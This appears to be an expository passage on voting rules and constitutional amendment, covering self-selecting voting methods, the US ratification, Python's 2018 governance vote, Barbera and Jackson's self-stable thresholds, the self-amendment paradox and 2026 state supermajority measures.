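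In a very large electorate with three options, where every voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, the three methods do not all choose the same winner about 46.5% of the time, but the votes can converge in this way in 98.2% of cases. The figure is 98.8% if every division of the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely instead. In the remaining cases, each method chooses a different option. Voters then rank the methods exactly as they rank the options those methods choose, so each method chooses itself at every level and the dispute never ends.

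The result extends to other methods that give one point for a first choice, $s$ points for a second and none for a third. If a group is considering three of these, with $s_1>s_2>s_3$, the votes can converge in all but the deadlocked cases when

$$s_3\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{or}\quad s_2\le\frac{1+s_3}{2-s_3}$$

Plurality, Borda and anti-plurality give a second choice 0, ½ and 1 points respectively, which just meets the condition. If the middle method gave it 0.6 points, the condition would fail and the guarantee would no longer hold.

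The 98% figure slightly overstates how often a panel will agree, because it includes every case in which at least one path leads to agreement. Suppose the panel splits five to four, with five ranking the drafts A, B, C and four ranking them B, C, A. Plurality chooses A, and the other two methods choose B. The five rank plurality first but don't care about the order of the other two, since both lead to B. If everyone ranks Borda above anti-plurality, plurality chooses itself and the other two choose Borda, so the same split can recur forever. If members divide more evenly on how to order Borda and anti-plurality, later votes can bring all three methods to A.

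A more basic difficulty is that the panel must already have agreed to consider only these three methods, and it must know who votes and that the votes count equally. Because someone had to decide these things first, convergence does more to solve the problem of strategy than the problem of authority. Relying on convergence also assumes that people judge a method only by its results, but they may care about privacy, simplicity or fairness as well.

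### Ratifying an unauthorised start

Many founders have begun without authority and asked for approval afterwards. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that citizens draft and keep revising the principles for a national AI model, with Denmark as their example. They accept that this would have to start in a similar way. Citing the political theorist Jon Elster, they concede that the authority to legitimise a founding can't exist before the founding. Somebody has to decide who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participant has agreed to anything. They ask the designers to be honest about who they are, what mandate they have and whom they answer to, and expect much of the constitution's legitimacy to come from later revisions.

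In the simulation, the process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens, but only assuming that 75% of the seats on the deliberating committee went to people with good intentions. The first selection of the committee is therefore very important, and the citizens can't have authorised it.

The best-known case is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. In February 1787 Congress called it for the sole purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation. Twelve states, all but Rhode Island, sent delegates to Philadelphia. Some Pennsylvanians wanted to deny the small states an equal vote, but the convention took its first voting rule, one vote per state, from the existing Congress, which was part of the system it was about to replace.

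The delegates wrote a new constitution and had to say how it would take effect. Under the Articles, Rhode Island alone could have stopped it. The delegates considered numbers from seven states to all thirteen and settled on nine, which Congress already required for its most important decisions. Article VII said that ratification by nine states would establish the Constitution among the states that ratified. It also gave the decision to specially elected conventions instead of the state legislatures, which stood to lose power.

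In *Federalist* No. 40, James Madison admitted that the convention had exceeded its instructions on this point. He thought it absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve, and reminded readers that a majority in a state with a sixtieth of the population had already blocked a measure that all the others wanted.

Delaware ratified first, in December 1787, and New Hampshire became the ninth state in June 1788. Virginia followed by 89 votes to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. North Carolina did not ratify until November 1789. Rhode Island put the question to its voters, who rejected the Constitution by roughly ten to one in a poll that most supporters boycotted. Its convention ratified by 34 to 32 in May 1790, more than a year after the new government started work and days after the Senate voted to cut off trade with the state.

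Later consent is weak evidence that people approve of a founding if the founders set the terms. Each state formally consented to the Constitution, but the Philadelphia convention had chosen the threshold, the kind of body that would vote, and the text, which a state could not amend as a condition of joining. New York's delegates voted knowing that ten states had already ratified, so a refusal would have left New York outside the union, not returned all the states to the Articles. Most of the people who would live under the Constitution couldn't vote for delegates, because the states excluded women and enslaved people, and most states also excluded some poorer men.

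### How Python's developers chose a government

In July 2018 Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, gave up his role as its final decision-maker and said he would not appoint a successor. *Transfer of power* (Hastings, 2018) quotes his message to the other developers: "So what are you all going to do? Create a democracy? Anarchy? A dictatorship ..." The project had a parent body, the Python Software Foundation, and van Rossum was its president, but he wrote three days later that how to replace him was not for the foundation to decide.

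The developers agreed to write competing proposals for a form of government and vote on them, but first they needed a voting procedure. *PEP 8001* (Cannon, Heimes and colleagues, 2018) set one out, and called the task "having to choose how we will choose". (A PEP is a Python Enhancement Proposal, the project's usual form for proposing a change.) The first version came from developers who had met in person in September. They wanted the matter settled by the end of the year, or at the latest before Python's big conference in spring 2019.

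It wasn't clear who could vote. The project had four different lists of core developers, the people trusted to change Python's code, and some of them had not contributed for years. According to *An update on Python's governance* (2018), the group couldn't agree on what made a developer "active", so it let every core developer vote. It asked those who were inactive and planned to stay inactive to abstain, but nobody would check.

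They also disagreed about whether ballots should be secret. The early plan was to publish everyone's ballot under their name, as a parliament does. Several developers objected, and at least one planned not to vote. In an online poll, a large majority preferred secret ballots.

The counting method caused the most trouble. Attendees at the September meeting had picked instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Critics pointed out that this can eliminate a compromise that almost everyone likes but few people rank first. In late October, one critic, Nathaniel Smith, moved the document back to draft status. Smith accused some colleagues of trying to settle the disagreement "by pure fiat" (Edge, 2018, *Python gets a new governance model*).

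Smith then posted a poll in which developers could tick every counting method they would accept. This is itself a method, called approval voting, and some people objected to using it to choose among methods. Peters (2018), in *If you care about the voting method, please vote*, urged everyone to take part anyway, because there was no time "to pursue infinite regress to its end". Another developer, Donald Stufft, gave a more practical reason for using approval voting: the forum's software supported it.

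Of the 65 core developers with forum accounts, 25 voted. Twenty-one of them accepted the Condorcet method, which elects the option that beats every other option head-to-head, and instant-runoff came last. Brett Cannon then changed the procedure to Condorcet. Chris Jerdonek, who hadn't voted, complained that nobody had told him the poll could change anything. He wrote that the discussion already ran to 98 messages and that the people with the strongest reason to join it were those who disliked instant-runoff. Cannon (2018) replied in the same thread that he had never regarded the poll as binding and would have left the procedure alone if the result had been close. He therefore had a rough threshold in mind, but the voters didn't know about it.

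Stufft's defence of the poll was close to the idea of convergence. He argued that instant-runoff would have lost even if the developers had used it to count the poll and everyone who accepted it had ranked it first. Arguing about how to count the poll was therefore pointless. This is a good answer to people who disliked approval voting, but it doesn't address Jerdonek's complaint about who had voted and what they thought they were voting on.

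The main vote ran from 1 to 16 December, with seven proposals and an eighth option, "Further discussion". If no option beat all the others, the developers would vote again on those that had tied. Durbin (2018), in *Python governance vote (December 2018)*, the official announcement, reports that 62 of 94 eligible developers (66%) voted. PEP 8016, which puts an elected council of five in charge, beat every other option, including the runner-up by 40 votes to 22 and "Further discussion" by 57 to 4.

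Smith and Stufft, who had led the criticism of instant-runoff, also wrote PEP 8016, which they entered at the beginning of November. PEP 8016 didn't need the change in counting method to win, though a reader of Riker might suspect them of making the change to suit their proposal. When the published ballots are counted by instant-runoff, it still wins in the last round, again by 40 to 22. It also had the most first choices, with 18 developers ranking it alone at the top, against 12 for each of its two closest rivals.

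A post in the forum thread *Python governance vote (December 2018)* notes that there were no ties or cycles anywhere in the results and adds, "We were lucky in that way". With a closer result, the losers could have reopened the argument about the counting method, the poll that chose it or the inactive voters.

The new constitution is also harder to change than it was to adopt. *PEP 8016* (Smith and Stufft, 2018) requires two-thirds of the votes cast for any later amendment. It beat the runner-up by 40 votes to 22, or 64.5%, which is two votes short of that threshold. The comparison is a little unfair, since an amendment faces a yes-or-no vote, and the closest equivalent in December was the contest with "Further discussion", which PEP 8016 won easily. Still, if voters now preferred the runner-up by the same margin, they could not switch to it.

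Python's constitution had an amending rule, but the developers still had to agree on how to vote on a new election method. In 2025 one of them proposed electing the council by STAR, a method in which voters score the candidates. The proposal, *Adopting STAR voting*, notes that the constitution only partly specifies how to amend it, and begins its plan with the words "Assuming we can agree on how to run the vote". The developers did agree, and *PEP 8107* set up the election of the 2026 council under a version of STAR.

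## Setting the majority needed to change the rules

Python's developers chose a two-thirds majority for amending their constitution. They could instead have required unanimity, or let the threshold for ordinary decisions also apply to changing that threshold. Using a model of this choice that they finalized in 2004, Barbera and Jackson asked which arrangements a group would keep and which it would vote to replace. The answer depends on how the members expect to vote in future, and for some groups no single threshold lasts.

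### How a voter comes to prefer a threshold

In the model, $n$ voters will choose between the status quo and a change, which wins if at least $s$ of them vote for it. The voters pick this threshold $s$ before they know what the change will be. Voter $i$ knows only the probability $p_i$ of favouring it, and the voters' preferences are independent of one another. A panel member who likes most new instructions might have a probability of 0.8, and one who thinks there are already too many might have 0.2. Each voter scores 1 if the outcome matches their wish and 0 if it doesn't.

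Someone who favours the change gets it if at least $s-1$ of the others favour it too. Someone who opposes it keeps the status quo if at most $s-1$ of the others favour it. If $K_i$ is the number of other voters who favour the change, voter $i$'s expected score is

$$U_i(s)=p_i\,\Pr(K_i\ge s-1)+(1-p_i)\,\Pr(K_i\le s-1)$$

In words, this is the voter's chance of getting their way.

A voter's preferred threshold is the smallest number for which, if exactly that many people supported a change, the voter would probably be one of them. The chance of being among the supporters rises with their number, so as the threshold increases, a voter's score rises up to the preferred threshold and then falls, apart from an occasional tie between two neighbouring thresholds. Voters who are more likely to favour change never prefer a higher threshold than voters who are less likely to favour it.

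A threshold $s$ is self-stable if, for every alternative $s'$, fewer than $s$ voters would do better under the alternative:

$$\#\{i: U_i(s')>U_i(s)\}<s\quad\text{for every } s'\ne s$$

The majority needed to change the rules also applies to votes on changing that majority. A low threshold therefore makes it easy to change the rules, including the threshold itself.

The timing of a vote on the threshold also matters. Once everyone knows their view of the next proposal, the losing side doesn't have enough votes to change the threshold, as happened when the panel was about to vote on medical advice.

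Barbera and Jackson state this for every threshold, but it is false for low ones. If four votes out of ten are enough to pass anything, including a rule change, then four people can block a proposal that the other six support by first raising the threshold to seven. If the threshold is above half, a group that wants to decide on its rules separately should do so when no contested proposal is waiting.

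### Three groups

Suppose first that all nine panel members have the same probability, only 0.01, of favouring a new instruction. If exactly four members support an instruction, each member has a four-in-nine chance of being one of them, and if five support it, the chance is five in nine. Everyone therefore wants instructions to pass with five votes and fail with four. The same reasoning works for any shared probability, because only the differences between voters matter. When all voters have the same probability and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. When the number is even, exactly half the votes is self-stable as well. These results can fail when voters have different probabilities.

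The second group has ten voters. Four are cautious, each supporting a change with probability 0.01, and six are eager, each supporting it with probability 0.99. If exactly three people support a change, almost certainly all three are eager, so an eager voter's chance of being one of them is just under a half. With four supporters that chance is nearly two-thirds, so the eager voters prefer a threshold of four. By the same reasoning, the cautious voters prefer a threshold of eight. Seven supporters are probably the six eager voters and one cautious voter, and eight are probably the six eager voters and two cautious ones, so a cautious voter's chance of being a supporter first exceeds a half at eight.

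The formula gives each voter's chance of getting their way:

| Threshold | Each eager voter | Each cautious voter | Average number satisfied, out of ten | Result of a vote on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.00% | 1.00% | 5.98 | The four raise it |
| 5 | 98.95% | 1.14% | 5.98 | The six lower it to 4 |
| 6 | 95.30% | 6.62% | 5.98 | The six lower it to 4 |
| 7 | 4.71% | 97.17% | 4.17 | No change |
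| 8 | 1.06% | 99.00% | 4.02 | No change |

Everyone would raise a threshold below four and lower one above eight. Only seven and eight are self-stable. At seven, the cautious voters would prefer eight and the eager voters would prefer a lower threshold, but neither side has the seven votes needed to change it.

The group usually splits six to four on a proposal, and under either of these two thresholds the four usually win. The thresholds last because the six don't have enough votes to remove them.

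No threshold is self-stable in the third group. It has five voters, three with a probability of 1/2, one with 3/8 and one with 3/16. Their preferred thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

| Threshold | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Result of a vote on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% | All five raise it to 2 |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% | Voters 4 and 5 raise it to 3 |
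| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% | Voters 1, 2 and 3 lower it to 2 |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% | Voters 1 to 4 lower it to 3 |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% | All five lower it to 4 |

In every row, the people who want the change have enough votes to make it. (The working paper names voters 3 and 4 as those who would raise the threshold from two to three, but voter 3 prefers two. It should name voters 4 and 5.) Wherever this group starts, it can end up alternating between two and three.

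Voters 1, 2 and 3 gain only a fifth of a percentage point by moving the threshold from three to two, though, so they would leave it at three if holding a vote took even a little effort or money. In a group with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.41 and 0.23, which also has no self-stable threshold, the same move gains the first three voters 1.6 percentage points.

Barbera and Jackson show that less than half of all possible groups lack a self-stable threshold, because whenever a group lacks one, its mirror image, in which every probability $p$ becomes $1-p$, has one. A group with only two kinds of voter always has at least one self-stable threshold. Simple majority is self-stable if the group is symmetric, so that each voter with a probability of 0.3, for example, has a counterpart with 0.7.

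Some groups have several self-stable thresholds with a gap between them, so the rule they end up with can depend on the rule they start with. With five voters at 0.01 and eleven at 0.99, the self-stable thresholds are 6, 12, 13 and 14. If this group starts at 12, it will stay there. If it starts at simple majority, which is 9 votes, the eleven will lower the threshold to 6, where it will stay.

### Why the best rule on average may not last

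In this model, the larger side always wins under simple majority. No other threshold can satisfy more people in any single vote, so none can satisfy more on average, whatever probabilities the voters have. If the number of voters is even, a threshold of exactly half does equally well, because its result differs from that of simple majority only when the two sides are the same size.

Douglas Rae conjectured in 1969 that simple majority was best in this sense and supported it with examples. Schmitz and Troeger credit him with pioneering the comparison of voting rules by what voters can expect from them. Taylor (1969) proved Rae's conjecture in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. In 1972, Wade Badger and Richard Curtis each studied voters with differing probabilities.

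But a vote on the threshold depends on how many people gain, not on how much each person gains or loses. In the group of ten, simple majority requires six votes. Lowering this to four raises each eager voter's chance of getting their way by 3.7 percentage points and reduces each cautious voter's by 5.6. The four cautious voters lose slightly more in total than the six eager voters gain, but the change passes because six votes are enough. Under the thresholds that do last in this group, about four people get their way on average, compared with about six under simple majority.

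Simple majority would be safe if rule changes needed everyone's consent. A change that made every voter better off would raise their total welfare, but no threshold gives a higher total than simple majority. At least one voter would therefore lose or gain nothing from any change, and that voter could block it.

### Adding a second threshold

In a two-level constitution, $s$ is the threshold for ordinary decisions and a separate threshold $S$ governs any change to $s$. The pair is self-stable if, for every alternative to $s$, fewer than $S$ voters would do better under it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has at least two kinds of self-stable pair:

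- Simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for rule changes. If the number of voters is odd, unanimity minus one also works.
- The median of the voters' preferred thresholds for ordinary decisions, with any amendment threshold of at least a simple majority. Fewer than half the voters want to go higher than the median and fewer than half want to go lower, so neither side can win.

Both solve the problem of the five voters. They could require three votes for ordinary decisions and five for rule changes. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would still like to lower the threshold to two, but they would need voters 4 and 5 to agree. Alternatively, they could require two votes for ordinary decisions, which is the median of their preferred thresholds, and three for rule changes. Voters 4 and 5 would want to raise the threshold for ordinary decisions but would be one vote short.

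Pairing simple majority with unanimity works for a group of any size, and nobody has to know the probabilities. But unanimity protects bad rules. In the group of ten, it would preserve every threshold from four to eight, because any move within that range hurts either the six or the four. It also gives every member the kind of veto that Rhode Island used to block the import duty.

The median pair is more flexible, but to choose it a sponsor would need to know how often each member is likely to favour change, and the right threshold could move when members leave or join. The median may also be less than half the votes, which lets separate groups of members pass opposite decisions, as on the panel of thirteen with a threshold of five. This matters less when a decision is hard to undo, such as admitting a new member who can't be expelled.

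A group can also keep a one-level constitution and rule out thresholds below simple majority. Voters who wanted a lower threshold then prefer simple majority, and the median of the preferred thresholds is always self-stable. In the group of five, the first four voters now prefer a threshold of three and the fifth prefers four. Three is self-stable because only the fifth voter would want to change it. In the group of ten, simple majority also becomes self-stable, since the six can no longer lower it and the four can't raise it.

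This small restriction has a large effect, and a sponsor could easily adopt it. But even this arrangement needs one rule that an ordinary vote can't change, which is the floor itself. If the six could vote to abolish the floor, they would do so and then lower the threshold to four. The floor also doesn't guarantee that simple majority will last, because the voters will raise the threshold if the median preferred threshold is higher.

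### When one half and two-thirds is not enough

Many constitutions require a simple majority for ordinary decisions and a two-thirds majority for amendments. This combination is stable in the group of ten, because two-thirds of ten rounds up to seven votes, and neither the six members who want a lower threshold nor the four who want a higher one can reach that number.

The same combination fails in the group of sixteen. A simple majority there is nine votes, and two-thirds rounds up to eleven. There are eleven eager voters, so they can lower the threshold for ordinary decisions whenever they like. Requiring three-quarters, or twelve votes, would stop them.

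Roughly, the combination fails if two-thirds of the members would like to move the ordinary threshold in the same direction. Barbera and Jackson give a condition under which it holds. Let $z_i=p_i/(1-p_i)$ be voter $i$'s odds of favouring a change, so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. For a group with an even number of voters, simple majority together with an amendment threshold of $S$ is self-stable if

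$$n-S<\#\Big\{i:\ z_i\ge\sum_{k\ne i}\lambda^i_k z_k\Big\}<S$$

The sum is a weighted average of the other voters' odds, with weights $\lambda^i_k$ that add up to one. The expression in the middle counts the voters whose odds are at least as high as this average. These voters would accept lowering the ordinary threshold from a simple majority. If $S$ is two-thirds, they must make up more than a third of the group and less than two-thirds. The group of ten meets this condition because it has six such voters. The group of sixteen has eleven, which is more than two-thirds, so it does not.

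Whether the group is lopsided matters more than how strongly its members disagree. If it is split into two equal camps with opposite views, neither can change the rule without votes from the other, but a large camp can change it over the objections of a few holdouts.

In the group of sixteen, lowering the threshold would improve each eager voter's chance of getting their way by less than one in 10,000. Each has a 99% chance of favouring any change, so proposals rarely fall short of nine votes, and the eager voters might not bother to lower the threshold. Less extreme groups have more to gain. Suppose seven of the nine panel members favour a new instruction 70% of the time and the other two favour one 10% of the time. Lowering the threshold from five votes to four would improve each of the seven members' chances of getting their way by 2.4 percentage points. A two-thirds majority of nine is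 six, so the seven could make this change against the wishes of the other two.

### Independent votes and equal stakes

The model assumes that voters decide independently. Real groups often have blocs, and then a voter's chance of being among a proposal's supporters may not rise steadily with the number of supporters. Suppose the panel has a bloc of three and a bloc of six, and that some proposals appeal only to the three, some only to the six, and some to everyone. Members of the smaller bloc would be happy with a threshold of three, which lets their own proposals pass, or seven, which stops the six from acting alone. They like five least, because it blocks their proposals and lets the others' pass. Their preferences therefore have two peaks, a case the proofs don't cover. Barbera and Jackson note that the results still hold under some natural kinds of correlation, but a committee divided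 into parties may need a different analysis.

In the model, everyone also has the same stake in every decision, and getting a wanted change is worth exactly as much as avoiding an unwanted one. Suppose that all nine panel members are alike, but an unwelcome instruction hurts an opponent three times as much as a welcome one benefits a supporter. If six members support an instruction, a member has a six-in-nine chance of gaining one unit and a three-in-nine chance of losing three, so on average she loses. With seven supporters, she gains a little on average. Everyone therefore prefers a threshold of seven, so simple majority isn't self-stable even though the voters are identical.

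When voters differ in both their stakes and how likely they are to want change, more of the theory fails. Barbera and Jackson report that a group with two kinds of voter may then have no self-stable threshold. The results about the ordering of voters' preferences still hold if the people more likely to want change also care more about getting it, which is plausible but not certain.

According to *Voting as a Lottery* (Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli, 2016), voters who dislike risk, or who are pessimistic about how the majority will vote, prefer higher thresholds, while those who feel powerful prefer lower ones. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, also leads people to prefer more protective rules. A panel whose members fear one bad instruction could therefore choose a supermajority even if they all expect to agree most of the time.

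### More than two options

Every vote in the model is between the status quo and one change. That suits decisions such as admitting a member or approving an instruction, but not choosing among three drafts. The restriction also makes it easier for a threshold to be self-stable, because the threshold only has to avoid defeat by each challenger in turn, and the status quo wins unless a challenger gets enough votes. In 2000 the economist Semih Koray studied a stricter test, in which voters use a rule to choose from a list of rules that includes it, and the rule passes if it is the one chosen. If voters can hold a wide enough range of preferences, the only rules that always pass are dictatorial, meaning that one person decides everything.

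Barbera and Jackson's model does not include who makes the proposals, though they acknowledge that the agenda may interact with the voting rule. An unstable threshold could last for years if a chair who likes it keeps challenges off the agenda. Someone who controls the agenda could also schedule a vote on changing the threshold for when it is most likely to pass. The model also treats membership as fixed and gives every vote the same weight.

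Barbera and Jackson suggest testing their mathematical results against the record of the United States Senate. One could use past votes on bills to estimate each senator's probability of supporting change. If the model is right, the senators with relatively high probabilities should be the ones who oppose making it harder to end a debate. A panel could do something similar with its own records. If past votes show that seven of nine members usually favour new instructions and two rarely do, a two-thirds requirement won't stop the seven from changing the ordinary threshold.

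### Voters who look ahead

Voters in the model compare the current threshold with one alternative, as if the new threshold would last. In a one-level constitution, this can hurt them. If the group of ten starts with simple majority, the six eager voters lower the threshold from six to four, which raises their chance of getting their way from 95% to 99%. But four votes are now enough to change the rules, so the four cautious voters raise the threshold to eight. The six eager voters then have a 1% chance of getting their way and need eight votes to change the threshold again.

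Six people who foresaw this would lower the threshold only to five. They would get almost everything they wanted, and the four would be one vote short of raising it again. Five isn't self-stable by the definition, since the six would still prefer four if four could last, but it is stable if they understand that four can't last.

The five voters could also stop cycling by looking ahead. Voters 1, 2 and 3 gain 0.2 points by lowering the threshold from three to two. But voters 4 and 5 can then raise it as high as four, and the other three would lose about 11 points before they managed to lower it again, so they would do better to leave it at three. A group without a self-stable threshold therefore won't necessarily keep changing its rules, and a group that has one may settle on a different threshold.

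A central idea in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) is that people who change a constitution today have to consider what further changes the new one will make possible.

In *Dynamic Stability and Reform of Political Institutions*, Lagunoff (2008) models a society that uses its current voting rule in every period to choose both a policy and the next period's rule. Citizens care about the whole future, and they value a rule only for the policies it leads to. A rule's stability depends on whether its choices are consistent over time. These choices can be thought of as made by one person with their own goals, who picks next period's rule today. The rule is stable if this person would make the same choice when asked again next period, and if that choice is also the best one now.

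In Lagunoff's example, citizens vote on a tax that pays for a public good, and richer citizens want a lower tax. Under simple majority, the citizen with median wealth has the deciding vote. Even if the rich get richer faster than everyone else, the order of wealth stays the same, so this citizen keeps the deciding vote and has no reason to give it up. If votes were proportional to wealth, the deciding vote would gradually pass to the richest citizen. Whoever holds it at first may switch to simple majority to keep it.

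Lagunoff therefore finds simple majority more durable than Barbera and Jackson do, but the two models are used to answer different questions. In Lagunoff's example, citizens choose between two rules, and the same person remains decisive under one of them. They can't adjust the threshold one vote at a time, which is what causes problems for the eager voters in the group of ten. The general theorem covers many more rules, but it doesn't prove that a group will always have a consistent way of choosing among them.

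Lagunoff also considers people who can act outside the vote. For example, a ruling elite that fears a revolt may promise lower taxes, but the other citizens may not believe it, because the elite can raise taxes again once the danger has passed. Giving those citizens a vote makes the promise credible, so an elite may give up a voting rule even if that rule serves it well in every ballot.

The same person can also want different things at different ages. *Voting on majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2004) models citizens of different ages voting on reforms that cost money at first and pay off later. Older citizens are more reluctant to approve reforms because they have less time to enjoy the benefits, or because they are wealthier and pay more of the taxes. When these citizens vote on the majority required for future reforms, they choose a supermajority.

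Consider a 45-year-old voter who has the deciding vote today under simple majority. In ten years she will be 55 and more cautious, but simple majority will then give the deciding vote to someone else who is 45. She would prefer that a 55-year-old have it. If 65% of the electorate is younger than 55, raising the threshold to 65% achieves this. The result holds even when age is only one of several influences on how people vote. Voters who expect to become harder to persuade therefore have a reason to want a high threshold for ordinary decisions. This differs from entrenchment, which aims to protect the voting rule itself.

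## Making rules hard to change

Voters who want a rule to last can adopt a stricter procedure for changing it, as Python's developers did with their two-thirds requirement. But that procedure is also a rule, and somebody will eventually want to change it.

### Whether an amendment clause can amend itself

Suppose the nine-member panel has this clause: a change to our rules is valid if, and only if, at least six members vote for it. Six members now vote to replace "six" with "seven". The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that a change like this involved a contradiction. He gave his fullest account in a 1969 article, which Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of the book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), sets out as a short deduction. For the panel, it would go like this:

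1. A change is valid if and only if at least six members vote for it.
2. Six members voted for the new clause.
3. The new clause is therefore valid, so a change is valid if and only if at least seven members vote for it.

A change with exactly six votes is valid under the first line and invalid under the third. The conclusion contradicts a premise, which can't happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. Ross believed that a new law gets its authority by following logically from existing law. If he was right, the panel can never use its amendment clause to change the clause itself.

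Amendment clauses do change in practice, so Ross needed another source of authority for the new ones. He proposed an unwritten rule above every constitution that people must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. The six members would then be naming a successor, and no rule would be amending itself. The unwritten rule can never change, because changing it would require another rule above it.

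That would stop the regress, but only by assuming a rule that nobody made. Suber argues in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that wanting to avoid a contradiction may justify making a law, but is a poor reason to think the law already exists.

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had answered an earlier version of Ross's argument in 1964 by saying that the two clauses apply to different periods. The panel uses the six-vote rule until it adopts the seven-vote rule, and uses the seven-vote rule from then on. This is no more contradictory than a shop closing at five last year and at six this year.

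Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox* covers two responses from Ross. He accepted that the two clauses are never in force together, but said their contents still contradict each other, which is why the newer one displaces the older. He also held that a conclusion loses its support when its premise is removed, so once the panel has repealed the six-vote clause, nothing authorises the seven-vote clause.

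Suber thinks Hart's reply fails against anyone who shares Ross's view of law. He prefers an answer based on Hart's own theory, in which law ultimately gets its authority from the people and officials who accept it. The parties to a contract can replace a clause that forbids revoking it, because the contract got its force from their agreement. By Suber's count, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses. No court had struck down any of these changes, and apparently nobody but Ross had called one contradictory.

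Hart's simpler reply is probably good enough for a panel, which can easily write "until changed under this clause" into its rules, though Suber had never seen an amendment clause that explicitly addressed whether it applied to itself. Suber's own answer is that acceptance makes a rule binding. If so, people may also accept a change that breaks the amendment clause, as Americans did in 1788. Suber considers this unlikely in most cases, but a strict amendment rule works only while people continue to treat it as binding.

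Hart also asked whether an all-powerful lawmaker could give up some of its power. A lawmaker with *continuing* power can change anything except its own future freedom to make changes, while one with *self-embracing* power can also limit itself permanently. Five members of a panel with self-embracing power could vote to fix the threshold at seven for ever. Most groups fall in between, allowing a majority to make later changes harder but not impossible.

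### How a small majority can bind a larger one

Suppose five of the nine members raise the threshold for everything, including rule changes, from five votes to seven. A month later, two of the five regret it. Six members now want the old rule back, but they need seven votes, so they can't undo a change that only five members made.

Until 2006, a simple majority of voters could amend Florida's constitution. That November, 57.8% of voters approved an amendment that raised the threshold to 60%, more than the amendment itself received. In 2024, an amendment to protect abortion rights failed with 57% of the vote. In November 2026, an amendment to let the state's emergency reserve grow from 10% to 25% of a year's net general revenue failed with 59.3% (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote*).

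An even smaller majority did this in Arizona in 2022, when just under 51% of voters chose to require 60% approval for future ballot measures that raise taxes.

California school districts used to need the approval of two-thirds of local voters to issue bonds. In November 2000, Proposition 39 lowered this to 55% for most school bonds. It passed with 53.4% of the statewide vote, which was enough because California amends its constitution by simple majority. The same share would not have passed a school bond under either the old rule or the new one. This reversed the usual two-level arrangement, since changing the rule was easier than passing a bond under it.

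Talmon and Shapiro (2021) use a similar case to show how rules that are easy to amend can lead to chaos. If a majority can change the rules, a group with three-fifths of the votes that keeps losing under a two-thirds rule can lower the threshold to three-fifths and then get its way. A high threshold for ordinary decisions therefore gives a minority little protection unless the threshold is also hard to change.

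### The votes of 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in three states rejected 60% thresholds that their legislatures had proposed. The proposals had different scopes:

- North Dakota's Measure 1 would have covered all future amendments to the state constitution. It lost by about 56% to 44%, according to KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026).
- South Dakota's Amendment L would also have covered amendments to the constitution. It lost by 58% to 42%, and Heidelberger (2026), in *Voters Nix Two Legislative Attacks on Direct Democracy*, counts it as the third such attempt in eight years.
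- Utah's Amendment B would have covered only citizens' initiatives that raise taxes. It was losing by 62% to 38% in the early returns that Gehrke (2026) reports in *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state*.

Utah's proposal would have made some ordinary laws harder to pass, since initiatives there can't amend the constitution. The other two proposals would have made it harder to amend the state constitution, including any 60% rule that voters had just added to it.

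Supporters of the North Dakota measure argued that rich out-of-state groups could change the constitution too easily. Opponents replied that the measure would let 40% of voters plus one veto changes. One Washington group spent more than $1.9 million against the measure, and a fund aligned with the governor, who supported it, spent more than $1.5 million in favor.

It's hard to say how settled these opinions are. In Utah, a poll in early September found half of voters in favour of Amendment B and 21% against. By late October, after a campaign in which opponents far outspent supporters, the same firm found 34% in favour and 56% against. People may not have firm views about thresholds until someone explains what they would block.

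In August, Missouri's legislature had asked voters to approve a stricter rule, which would have required an initiative to win in each of the state's eight congressional districts. If turnout were equal across districts, half the voters in one district, or about a sixteenth of the state's voters, could have blocked a measure that everyone else supported. Only 19.7% voted for the proposal (Winger, 2026, *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*).

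In November, Californians also rejected Proposition 43, which would have raised the threshold for local taxes that pay for specific services to two-thirds of the vote, as Yu (2026) reports in *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*.

### A new threshold that has to pass its own test

Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (*In the Beginning there were n Agents*, 2020) propose a way to keep small majorities from binding larger ones. They start with a group that has no rules and ask it to accept a few principles, such as treating all voters alike and never passing two incompatible proposals. Many thresholds satisfy these principles, all of which require more than half the members. A further principle is to start with the lowest threshold, so the group begins with simple majority. They admit that a group could replace this principle and begin with unanimity.

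To govern later changes, they add a requirement called *posterior consistency*. A change to the voting rule must pass under the current rule and also under the rule it would introduce. They describe this as a safeguard against hypocrisy. Write $\delta$ for the current threshold and $\delta'$ for the proposed one, both as shares of the members and neither below one half. The group may move from $\delta$ to $\delta'$ only if

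$$\text{share of members who prefer } \delta' \text{ to } \delta \;>\; \max(\delta,\delta')$$

Changing the threshold requires enough votes to meet the current threshold or the proposed one, whichever is higher. If several new thresholds qualify, the group adopts the one furthest from the current threshold. If none qualifies, the group keeps the current threshold.

The proof assumes that each member has an ideal threshold and supports a change only if it moves towards that ideal without passing it. Suppose the panel's threshold is five votes. One member wants to keep it, two want six and six want eight. Raising it to eight would need eight votes but get only six, and raising it to seven would need seven but also get six. Raising it to six needs six votes and gets eight, so the panel adopts that threshold. Abramowitz and colleagues also consider a version in which the group moves to the nearest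 qualifying threshold instead of the furthest. If the group starts at simple majority and repeats this until no further change qualifies, it reaches the same threshold.

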